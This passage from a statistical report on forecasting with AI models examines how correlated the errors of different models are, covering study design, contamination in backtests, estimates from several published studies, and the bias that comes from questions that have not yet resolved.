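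As an illustration, let both models' Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over 200 independent questions. The 95% interval for each model's mean extends about 0.028 either side. If the scores were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference between the means would extend 0.039 either side. With a correlation of 0.9 it extends only 0.012, so a gap of 0.02 would be statistically significant even though the separate intervals overlap. Averaging forecasts adds the covariance term where a comparison subtracts it, which is why similar judges are easy to compare but gain little from being combined. (The r here is a correlation of scores, not of signed errors.)

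A near tie in a paired comparison does not show whether two models make the same mistakes. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 past questions. Opus led by 0.30 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from −2.68 to 3.35. But Opus was better at multiple-choice questions with one right answer, and Sonnet was better at those with several.

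### What the organisers have to keep

A leaderboard discards most of what an estimate of correlation requires. An archive should contain:

- **Every forecast, including failures.** Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, which removes some of the worst errors. Ma and colleagues give refusals and invalid answers a score of zero, so two models that refuse the same questions would appear to share mistakes of judgment.
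- **The time of each forecast.** Two judges that answer a week apart have different information.
- **The model version and prompt.** Outside makers could update their bots during the spring season, so one name on the leaderboard may cover several judges.
- **The documents that each judge retrieved.** Without them, nobody can tell whether the judges overlooked a fact or misread it.
- **Repeated samples.** Metaculus's own bots typically forecast each question five times and submit only a combined figure. The five separate forecasts show how much a judge varies from one run to the next.

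### Separating the model from the set-up

Metaculus gave its own bots the same prompt of about 30 lines, and most of them the same news service, AskNews. This is a fair way to rank models, but it also creates dependence among their forecasts. According to the prompt, good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. If the bots overdo this, they will all miss the same surprises, and the resulting correlation will seem to come from the models themselves. A news service that failed to return the steelworks' closure notice would have a similar effect.

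Metaculus also ran eleven bots that all used one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. Their scores were close, but as the three-judge example shows, this doesn't mean that they made the same errors. To separate the effects of models and searches, one needs a crossed design, in which every model works with every search system and answers each question several times. We can then split each signed error, after subtracting the judge's mean error, into five parts:

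signed error = Q + M + S + I + R

All judges on the question share Q, all forecasts by the same model share M, and all forecasts that use the same search system share S. Each combination of model and search system has its own I, and each run has its own R. If these parts are uncorrelated, the covariance of two forecasts' errors is the sum of the variances of the parts they share. The table uses invented variances of 0.10 for Q, 0.02 for M, 0.03 for S, 0.01 for I and 0.04 for R, which add up to 0.20.

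| What the two forecasts share | Common parts | Signed-error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor search system | Q | 0.50 |
| Model only | Q, M | 0.60 |
| Search system only | Q, S | 0.65 |
| Both, in separate runs | Q, M, S, I | 0.80 |

A study that gave every model the same search system would report a correlation of 0.65 between models. If a ministry's judges used different search systems, the correlation between them would be 0.50, so the study would make the ministry's panel look worse than it is.

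Most of this can be measured before any question resolves. Subtracting one signed error from another on the same question cancels the outcome and Q, which both errors share. The differences between forecasts are therefore enough to estimate the variances of M, S, I and R on the day the judges answer. The ministry could find out this week whether its judges disagree because they run on different models or because they found different documents. It would still not know the variance of Q, which contains the outcome noise, the effects of a common prompt and any mistakes that all the models learned in training. Testing another prompt would help isolate the prompt's share, but estimating the rest of Q's variance requires outcomes.

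Two models with the same search tool may read different things. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question, far fewer than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did with the same tools. A stricter design would give every model the same fixed set of documents.

The design is affordable for short questions. Running each of four models five times with each of three search systems produces 60 forecasts per question, or 18,000 for 300 questions. Ma and colleagues collected 24,300. At the prices they recorded, running one model once on 300 questions cost between $0.49 for GPT-OSS 120B and $64.74 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 60 runs would cost about $30 to $3,900 in model calls, depending on the model.

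### Discussion between judges

In some panels, the models share their reasoning before giving a final answer. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three. Each model forecast a question separately, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. The researchers either gave all three members the same background information or split it among them.

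They scored each group's median by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. The last column shows the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
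| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | 0.047 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | 0.061 |

Only the groups of different models with the same information improved significantly. This result depends on pairing each before score with its after score. The separate 95% intervals for the before and after scores extend more than 0.08 either side and overlap almost completely, but the reported standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores.

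The evidence is still thin. The one significant change is smaller than the study's minimum detectable effect, and studies with limited power tend to exaggerate the effects that they do detect. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for running four tests, and a simple correction (multiplying the p-value by four) gives 0.068. The contrast between the kinds of group is somewhat better supported. With the same information for all, the changes differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if we treat them as independent. With split information, the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. The split also turned out to be a weak test of pooling knowledge, because the extra information did not significantly improve the models' forecasts even before the discussion. (The paper variously gives 606 and 202 as the sample size for the groups of copies, and its test statistics match 202.)

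Forecasts made after a discussion can't show how independent the judges were before it, even if the discussion improves accuracy. Suppose that two judges have independent judgment errors a and b with equal variances, and that each moves 30% of the way towards the other's forecast. Their new errors are 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b. The correlation between their judgment errors rises from zero to 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72, but the average of their forecasts doesn't change. Two judges that never spoke but started with a correlation of 0.72 would look the same. The ministry should therefore record each judge's answer before showing that judge anyone else's.

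### Tests on past questions

Even a tournament whose questions resolve quickly takes months. Metaculus (2026) also runs a faster series called MiniBench, made up of two-week contests with about 60 automatically written questions each. Tests on past questions are faster still, because the researcher can score the forecasts immediately. In these tests, the researcher picks a past date and lets each judge use only information that was public by then.

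The difficulty is contamination, which happens when a model sees the answer to a forecasting question in training or through search. Asking the model to pretend it doesn't know the answer is not enough. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores with this approach. Researchers have to control both what the model learns in training and what it can find through search.

Wang and colleagues built FABench, a test of 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of July 1, 2026. They chose that date to fall after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. An agent can search old versions of Wikipedia articles and an archive of 20.1 million news pages captured before that date. It can also search the live web, but another model first checks each page for information from after July 1. The checking model is not given the question or the answer, so it cannot select pages that point to the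 right outcome. It withheld 16% of the pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found later information in 14 that the standard check had let through.

All eight models that could search were more accurate when they did, and the archive alone provided about four-fifths of the gain from using both sources. Since the archive contains nothing from after July 1, most of the improvement can't have come from leaked answers. Search also led models to make the same mistakes. In one case, every published box-office forecast was too high, and the models followed the consensus. There is also some doubt about the questions, because their writers could see the outcomes in some cases.

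Ma and colleagues' OracleProto reuses old FutureX questions. A model may retrieve documents dated up to the day before a question resolves, and OracleProto admits the question for that model only if the model's stated training cutoff is no later than that day. The search engine first limits results by date, then a filter examines the content of each result without seeing the question.

Removing the filter and relying only on the date limit raised four models' scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points, more than the 11-point range among all 27 configurations in the main benchmark. Some of that increase came from legitimate evidence that the filter discards, rather than from leakage. An audit of 10,000 filtered search results found later facts in 1.37% of them. For one question, a race report from the last permitted day already gave the outcome.

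Neither method gives complete protection. Developers' stated training cutoffs are approximate, and a model may know more recent facts about some topics than others. The horizons are also much shorter than the ministry's six years. The median in FABench is 62 days, and OracleProto's models can search until the day before resolution.

### How contamination changes the correlation

Contamination makes judges look more accurate, but it can move their measured correlation in either direction. In the example below, two judges are each wrong on 30% of questions, and their phi coefficient and signed-error correlation are both 0.50. A leak then reveals the answers to a randomly chosen half of the questions, and any judge that sees the answers has zero error on those questions. Signed errors average zero before and after the leak.

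| Who has seen the answers | Phi coefficient | Signed-error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither judge | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, for the same half | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| One judge only | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Each judge for a different half | −0.18 | 0 |

When both judges see the answers to the same half of the questions, phi rises because all their mistakes fall in the other half. The signed-error correlation doesn't change, because the leak halves the covariance and both variances. When only one judge sees the answers, it no longer shares the other's mistakes on those questions, so both measures fall. If the judges see the answers to different halves, they are never wrong on the same question, however similar they were before. A misleading leak can also raise the signed-error correlation, for instance if both judges find a later page about a different event and mistake it for the answer.

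A faulty search filter is likely to affect every judge that uses the same search tool, whereas leaks through training depend on each model's cutoff. The stated cutoffs are April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a question was posed on May 1 and resolved two weeks later, only Claude could have learned the answer in training, so a set of such questions could make the two models look more independent than they are. The safest remedy is to estimate a panel's correlation only from questions posed after every member's training cutoff.

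## How correlated AI forecasters have been found to be

None of the main studies of real forecasts both uses only questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs and publishes an average error correlation. Spiro published one for three models, but asked them in 2025 about questions that had resolved as early as 2019. Aitchison and colleagues used a tournament that began after their models' training cutoffs, but measured how far apart the forecasts were rather than how correlated their errors were. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used 94 questions that resolved after the latest cutoff and correlated the models' errors, but gave no average. The ministry has to combine evidence from these three studies with work on tasks with known answers.

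### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question, with no news, and asked each model for a single probability without reasoning. The table shows the correlations between the models' signed errors.

| Pair | All 568 questions | Subset of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.76 |
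| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.78 |

To try to deal with contamination, Spiro made the subset by dropping the 154 questions on which all three models were right and put the probability of a yes above 95% or below 5%, reasoning that they had probably seen the answers. The mean correlation hardly changed, and Spiro takes this as a sign that leaked questions did not produce the correlation.

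The test is weaker than it looks. Every model's error on a dropped question is close to zero, so dropping these questions raises the covariance and the variances in nearly the same proportion, and the correlation would have stayed about the same whether or not the answers had leaked. The filter also keeps any question that only one or two of the models had seen, and one-sided leaks make models look more independent than they are. (The published scores don't quite fit the filter either. Dropping 154 questions with squared errors below 0.0025 should raise GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to about 0.250, but Spiro reports 0.242.)

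### Do the models act as one?

Spiro concludes that the three models are "in effect, a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.77, the standard formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. The paper's 1.3 happens to equal 1/0.77, the most that any number of models with this correlation could reach. The formula printed beside the 1.3 can't be right, because it makes the error of an average shrink as the correlation grows.

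Averaging the three models would improve accuracy, although their effective number of 1.18 seems to support the idea of a single oracle even more strongly. Spiro doesn't score the average, but we can calculate its Brier score from the published scores, biases and correlations. It is about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and 0.175 for the typical model. Averaging three copies of one model would have gained nothing. Metaculus's human crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions, so averaging closes 28% of the gap between the typical model and the crowd.

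The correlation of 0.77 also includes outcome noise. With bias removed, the models' signed errors have an average variance of 0.1625 and an average covariance of 0.1252. If, for illustration, the noise was 0.084, the same as the crowd's Brier score, subtracting it from each leaves a variance of 0.0785 and a covariance of 0.0412, which gives a judgment-error correlation of about 0.52. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about the noise.

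| Assumed outcome noise | Implied judgment-error correlation | Effective number of three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 0.084 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

Which row is right depends on what information counts as available. The crowd made mistakes, so given what it knew, the noise was probably below 0.084 and the correlation above 0.52. But the crowd may have known much more than the models, which had no access to news, and Spiro does not say how close to resolution the crowd's forecasts were. If only the models' information counts, the noise could exceed 0.084, and the correlation would then be below 0.52. Leaked answers are another problem, because the subtraction assumes that the models' errors don't depend on the outcome. On the 414-question subset, where the crowd scored 0.100, the same calculation gives a correlation of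 about 0.6.

The natural way to judge whether different models act as "a single oracle" is to compare the correlation between them with the correlation between two runs of the same model, but Spiro ran each model only once per question. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both correlations in their study of numerical estimates. The signed errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Different models' errors were therefore far from independent, but they were clearly less correlated than the errors of two runs of the same model.

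### The comparison with people

Spiro, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, says that the errors of people in a crowd typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro says the models' figure is three to five times higher, but doesn't say what kind of error the human figure describes. It is unlikely to be the signed error on questions like these.

Suppose again that outcome noise is 0.084, and that people's judgment errors are unbiased and independent. The correlation between two people's signed errors is then 0.084 divided by the Brier score of a typical individual. A correlation as low as 0.3 would require a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Skilled forecasters who each score 0.12 would have a signed-error correlation of 0.70, even though their judgment errors are independent. The models' 0.77 therefore can't be compared with the human figures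 of 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli offers a fairer comparison, though not for forecasts. Nine models classified short texts that 100 people had also labelled, and Kohli measured both human and model errors against the majority label. On three datasets, the nine models had an effective number between 2.2 and 2.5, while ten people had one between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing labels at random from the 100 people, not by tracking individuals. Some of the difference may also come from careless mistakes, which lower the correlation between annotators without making any of them more useful. Even so, the results are reasonable evidence that these models shared more of their mistakes than people did.

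If people consult the models before they forecast, human forecasts will gradually stop being an independent check. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro controlled for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out.

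The models may also have picked up human mistakes in training. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, Spiro compared the average errors of the models and the crowd across five topics and found a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both were about 25 percentage points too high. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only five topics and one of them had just six questions in the later period. The change between the two periods was not significant in a permutation test.

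### Which models improve a panel

Aitchison et al. and Douven both conclude that a panel should include models that differ from the rest, even at some loss of accuracy, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Aitchison and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had fine-tuned to forecast. They allowed five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 possible allocations on the same 113 questions. The best allocation used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

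They then excluded each model in turn, picked the best allocation of the remaining models, and measured how much the best score fell. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, excluding Grok lowered the best score by about 1.7 points and excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by about 0.6. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 each, so either could largely replace the other.

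Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok's value to its low correlation with the other models, but their Jensen-Shannon divergences don't measure error correlation. The 1.7-point loss from excluding Grok is better evidence that it complements the others, because that figure depends on outcomes. However, Aitchison and colleagues chose the best allocation and scored it on the same questions, which inflates its score and means that excluding a model can never appear to improve the result.

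They also give no confidence intervals. They regard the ranking of the models' contributions as robust and the exact sizes as indicative, but the ranking may be uncertain too. Suppose the difference between the best allocation with Grok and the best one without it has a standard deviation of 10 points per question. Over 113 independent questions, the 95% interval would extend 1.8 points on either side of the estimate, so a true difference of zero would be plausible. Choosing the allocation on half the questions and scoring it on the other half would be a better test.

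Douven asked 15 models, from small ones that run on a single computer to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold. None of the models could search. He used 160 older questions to train a logistic regression and a small neural network to combine the 15 forecasts, then tested both on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The plain average of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, the neural network 0.264 and the logistic regression 0.241.

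To interpret the regression's weights, Douven correlated each model's squared errors with those of the other 14 and averaged the results. Models with lower averages tended to get larger weights, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The rank correlation between weight and accuracy was −0.08. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

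This fits the idea that a good combination exploits independent errors, but the evidence is weak. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 has a p-value of about 0.07. Squared errors mostly reflect which questions are hard for a model, and a regression tends to divide weight among similar inputs, regardless of their accuracy. Many of the answers to the 160 training questions may also have been in the models' training data. Contamination clearly mattered in this study, because the averaged forecast of the large commercial models beat that of the small ones by 36% on the first 208 questions Douven collected, but by only 9% on the 94 later ones.

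The plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Doing so, without consulting any of the 15 models, would have achieved almost nine-tenths of the regression's improvement. The neural network also scored worse than 0.25. Douven found that a formula using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.243. But the formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so much of its success may come from staying close to 50%. Douven also derived it from a set of questions that included about half of the 94.

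The trained formulas did learn to tell yes questions from no questions to some extent. A randomly chosen yes question got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question 50% of the time with the plain average, the same as guessing, but 63% of the time with the regression and 66% with the neural network. The last two figures are a little over two standard errors above chance.

Although Douven gives no average error correlation, his Brier scores imply one. If an average of k judges scores B and its members score A on average, the formula for the variance of an average gives

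ρ = (k × B/A − 1) / (k − 1)

On the first 208 questions, the models scored 0.342 on average and the simple average of their forecasts scored 0.266, so ρ is about 0.76. This version of the signed-error correlation counts shared bias as shared error. The estimate is close to Spiro's 0.77, although these models were much less accurate, and it has the same weakness of including outcome noise.

Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, found that a mixture's accuracy depended much more on how accurate its members were than on how diverse their errors were. They built 4,928 mixtures from their 15 models. Among mixtures of five models, a mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members and of −0.10 with the average correlation between their errors. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each consisted of copies of one of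 the five. But the mixture wasn't detectably better than copies of the best of the five, and no mixture beat copies of the most accurate of the 15 models.

These results are compatible with those of Aitchison and colleagues. The factor that varies more across a set of models, whether accuracy or error correlation, will seem to matter more. Aitchison and colleagues' five models scored within a few points of each other, while the scores of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models varied widely. The ministry should therefore check how much its candidate models differ in accuracy before it accepts a weaker one for the sake of diversity.

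### Shared errors on tasks with known answers

Labelled benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, offer large samples with no outcome noise apart from mistakes in the labels.

Kohli's nine models came from seven developers. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the phi coefficient between their mistakes averaged 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges with the same error rates is less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost no accuracy.

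Kohli's phi coefficient of 0.39 is much lower than the correlations in the forecasting studies, partly because phi is a different measure. Kohli's judges were each wrong about a third of the time, and at that error rate a phi of 0.39 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59.

Some items are harder than others, and that alone would make judges fail together. Kohli tested this by sorting the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffling each judge's mistakes within each group. This kept the differences in difficulty between the groups but broke any other link between the judges, and the average phi fell to 0.06. Three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty, so the test probably understates the role of difficulty. Ambiguous labels don't explain the result either, since the effective number only rose to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80%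 of annotators agreed.

Choosing models from different developers helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.46.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

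Shared errors were also associated with the models' developer, accuracy and architecture. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, the increases were 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for higher accuracy, and a shared base architecture added about 8. Using more accurate models may therefore improve a panel less than hoped, because their mistakes may be more similar.

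Faulty answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and the leaderboard will count this as a shared mistake. The more accurate two models are, the larger the share of their apparent mistakes that comes from such questions. Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants, has a related problem. The correlation between the errors of two typical models from different companies was about 0.65, but any oddity in the human rating used as the right answer affects every model's error equally, just as outcome noise does.

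Fortuna and Bertalanič's task is the closest of these to forecasting because it involves estimating under uncertainty. Their 15 models answered 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee people drink at a conference. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten. The correlation between different models was 0.59, so a team of 30 would be equivalent to 1.65 independent judges. The correlation between runs of one model was 0.91, so a team of 30 copies would be equivalent to 1.10. Actual teams of 30 copies reduced a single model's error by only 1.7% in the median case.

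Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared tendency explained only 17% of the variation across problems in a typical model's average errors. Errors in the answer key weren't the main cause either, since removing the 5.5% of items whose answers Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged as possibly wrong made little difference. The study's main limitation is that it tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none of the 15 used extended reasoning.

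These studies show that models from different developers share errors of judgment even when the correct answer is fully knowable, so Spiro's 0.77 is hard to attribute to outcome noise alone. They also allow more precise comparisons of model families, prompts and repeated runs than forecasting data usually do. For example, Kohli's effective number of 2.18 has a 95% interval of only 2.07 to 2.31.

But they can't show how correlated a panel of forecasters is. A forecaster can go wrong because it didn't find a recent document or because it misjudged how quickly something would change, and a benchmark of settled facts tests for neither error. Benchmark items are also largely unrelated, whereas a single recession can make dozens of economic forecasts wrong at once. A benchmark could show the ministry whether its five judges misread employment tables in the same way, but not whether they all underestimate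 how far automation will spread in six years.

### Epidemic models and market prices

Shared errors also limit panels of forecasters that are not language models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) studied the COVID-19 models that research groups submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, comparing forecasts of weekly cases with the actual numbers between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.82, though grouping similar models by any method will raise the correlation within groups. They attribute the correlation to a narrow set of methods and most teams' heavy reliance on the same case, hospital and death data.

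The pairs of models were active at different times, which can produce odd correlations. One model correlated positively with a second and negatively with a third, even though the second and third were strongly correlated with each other. Errors in case numbers are also largest during big waves, so a few weeks may dominate the averages.

Dudley and Eisenberg also report that, in an evaluation of 28 models, the median model's average error was 87% of a simple baseline's, the combined forecast's was 66%, and the best single model's was 67%. They calculate that 28 independent and unbiased models, each with an error of 95%, would have a combined error of only 3%, but they get this figure by dividing the error by 28. Averaging divides the variance by 28, and therefore the typical error by the square root of 28, so the correct figure is about 18%. Under the corrected rule, an improvement from 87%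 to 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 if the models are equally accurate and unbiased. That is close to the 0.60 they measured, although the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths, not cases.

By contrast, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining an AI system's forecasts with prediction market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. In the system, several agents search the news and forecast separately, then a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. On the 1,610 market questions used in this test, the price alone had a Brier score of 0.1106, better than the system's 0.1258. On a smaller set of 76 market questions, the system scored 0.085 and the price 0.096, and the system improved to 0.075 when it could see the price.

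An AI forecaster can therefore add something to the judgment of many traders with money at stake, but its errors need to be only slightly independent of theirs to do so. Giving a second forecast a little weight improves the first whenever the average product of their signed errors is smaller than the first's Brier score. With Brier scores of 0.1106 for the first and 0.1258 for the second, this holds for any error correlation below 0.94.

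The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each used at five dates, and the five versions of a question share an outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date, and a system whose search results occasionally reveal the outcome would also improve on a market price. The result concerns an AI system and a market, so it doesn't show that two AI systems would complement each other. If anything, it suggests that the ministry might gain more from adding a source that isn't an AI system than from adding a sixth AI judge.

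### The estimates side by side

None of the figures below directly estimates the correlation between AI judges' judgment errors on long-horizon questions, which is what the ministry most wants to know. The measures are too different to average meaningfully.

| Source | Task | Questions | Measure | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Metaculus forecasts, three models | 568 | Signed-error correlation | 0.77 | Includes outcome noise, and models may have seen answers |
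| Aitchison and colleagues | Metaculus forecasts, five models | 113 | Loss from excluding a model | 1.7 points for Grok 4 | Same questions for choosing and scoring, no intervals |
| Douven | Manifold forecasts, 15 models | 94 | Rank correlation of weight with independence | 0.48 | Plain average worse than always answering 50% |
| Douven | Manifold forecasts, 15 models | 208 | Signed-error correlation implied by Brier scores | 0.76 | Includes outcome noise and leaked answers |
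| Alur and colleagues | AI system combined with market price | 1,610 | Improvement on the price alone | Positive | Compatible with correlations up to 0.94 |
| Kohli | Text classification, nine models | 1,000 | Phi coefficient | 0.39 | Settled answers, some of them ambiguous |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple choice, 71 models | 14,042 | Agreement when both are wrong | 60%, against 33% by chance | Says nothing about yes-or-no questions |
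| Kim and colleagues | Multiple choice, 349 models | 12,032 | Agreement when both are wrong | 42%, against 13% by chance | Says nothing about yes-or-no questions |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates, 15 models | 529 | Signed-error correlation, in powers of ten | 0.59 between models, 0.91 within one | Small open models only |
| Dudley and Eisenberg | COVID-19 case forecasts | Weekly, 2020 to 2022 | Signed-error correlation | 0.60 | Not language models, and pairs cover different periods |

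## What goes wrong while questions remain open

The ministry could collect the missing long-horizon evidence itself by putting 100 five-year questions to its judges today and calculating the judges' errors as the questions resolve. But until the five years are over, the resolved questions will not be a fair sample of the 100.

### Why the first answers mislead

Suppose each of 100 questions asks whether something will happen within five years, such as whether a particular country will leave a particular trade agreement. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the period. A question can resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no before the deadline, because the event might still happen on the last day. After one year, six questions have resolved, all of them yes. Judges that gave every event a 30% chance, which is right for the set as a whole, have a signed error of −0.7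 on all six.

An invented example shows how this affects a correlation. Two judges' forecasts vary around 30%. On each question, each judge tosses a separate coin to choose between 20% and 40%. The table gives the expected results.

| Time passed | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Mean signed error | Mean product of errors | Signed-error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |
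| 4 years | 24 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The mean product in the table is uncentred, which means it is calculated without first subtracting each judge's mean error. For four years it is more than twice its final value, and a ministry that relied on it then would conclude that the judges share a very large error.

Computing a correlation requires subtracting each judge's mean error, which creates a different problem. Every outcome so far is 1, so each signed error is the forecast minus 1. Subtracting the mean error cancels the 1 and leaves the forecast minus the judge's mean forecast. The error correlation is then just the correlation between the forecasts. It is zero here because of the coin tosses, but it would be high for two judges that both correctly identified which agreements were in trouble.

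Having more questions resolve yes doesn't improve the figures. They are the same after four years as after one, then change completely when 70 questions resolve no on the same day.

Question wording also affects the measured correlation while some questions remain open. Suppose half of the questions instead ask whether the country will stay in the agreement for five years, and the judges' forecasts change to match. These questions can resolve early only as no, which gives signed errors of about +0.7. The resolved questions now include errors of about −0.7 and about +0.7, so the correlation is 0.98 instead of zero, although the judges' opinions have not changed. Once all 100 questions have resolved, the correlation is 0.95 with either wording.

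Benchmarks often use only the questions that have resolved by a certain day. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) scored AI agents on 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by September 16, 2026. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Prophet Arena, kept only events that had resolved before October 11, 2025. Such a cutoff does no harm if every question has a fixed resolution date, but if some can resolve early, it favours events that happened quickly.

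### Waiting, fixed dates and censoring

The simplest remedy is to select questions by their scheduled resolution date, not their actual one. The ministry would set aside early answers and score all 100 questions together at the deadline. This needs no statistical model, but it takes the full five years.

Adding questions with earlier deadlines gives results sooner. The ministry could ask each judge for the probability that the event will happen within one, two, three, four and five years. After a year, all 100 of the one-year questions have answers, six yes and 94 no. If a judge assumes constant risk, a five-year probability of 30% implies 6.9% for the first year, since 1 − 0.931⁵ is about 0.30. The errors on these questions are a fair sample of one-year errors, but they don't show how the judges will perform over five years. The five questions about each agreement also form a question cluster,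 so they provide less information than five separate questions.

A time-to-event model can use questions that started on different days. Medical statisticians use such models when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they call those patients' survival times censored because they know only that each one is longer than the trial. In forecasting, each judge would give a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each date. The judge would then be scored on the probability the curve gave to what was observed, such as the event happening in the eighth month or not happening within a year.

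The open questions make a large difference. If q is the chance of an event in the first year and is the same for all 100 questions, the probability of the observed results is proportional to

q⁶ × (1 − q)⁹⁴

which is highest at q = 6%. Leaving out the open questions removes the second factor, and q⁶ is highest at 100%.

To correlate the judges' errors before every question has resolved, one can take the probability that each judge's curve gave to the event happening by now and subtract 1 if it has happened or 0 if it hasn't. Every question then contributes an error, including the open ones. But if a judge gave only a five-year probability, someone has to draw the curve. If the ministry assumes a constant risk but countries mostly leave trade agreements after elections, every judge's curve will be wrong at the same times, and the assumption will create a correlation that doesn't come from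 the judges.

The method also assumes that questions don't drop out for reasons connected with the outcome. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a review of old long-range forecasts that a variable may no longer be reliably measured by the time someone checks. If factories were closing, a government might stop publishing the number of factory jobs, and the questions that dropped out would then be mostly those with bad news.

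A fixed date is the best choice for most of the ministry's questions because it needs the fewest assumptions. The ministry's main question, whether the official count will be higher in six years than it is today, already has one.

### Interim scores on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed dates for some questions and interim scores for others. Each question generated from a data series requires eight forecasts, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. ForecastBench scores each forecast when its date arrives, and may correct the score later if the source revises its data. The first published results covered only the four shortest horizons.

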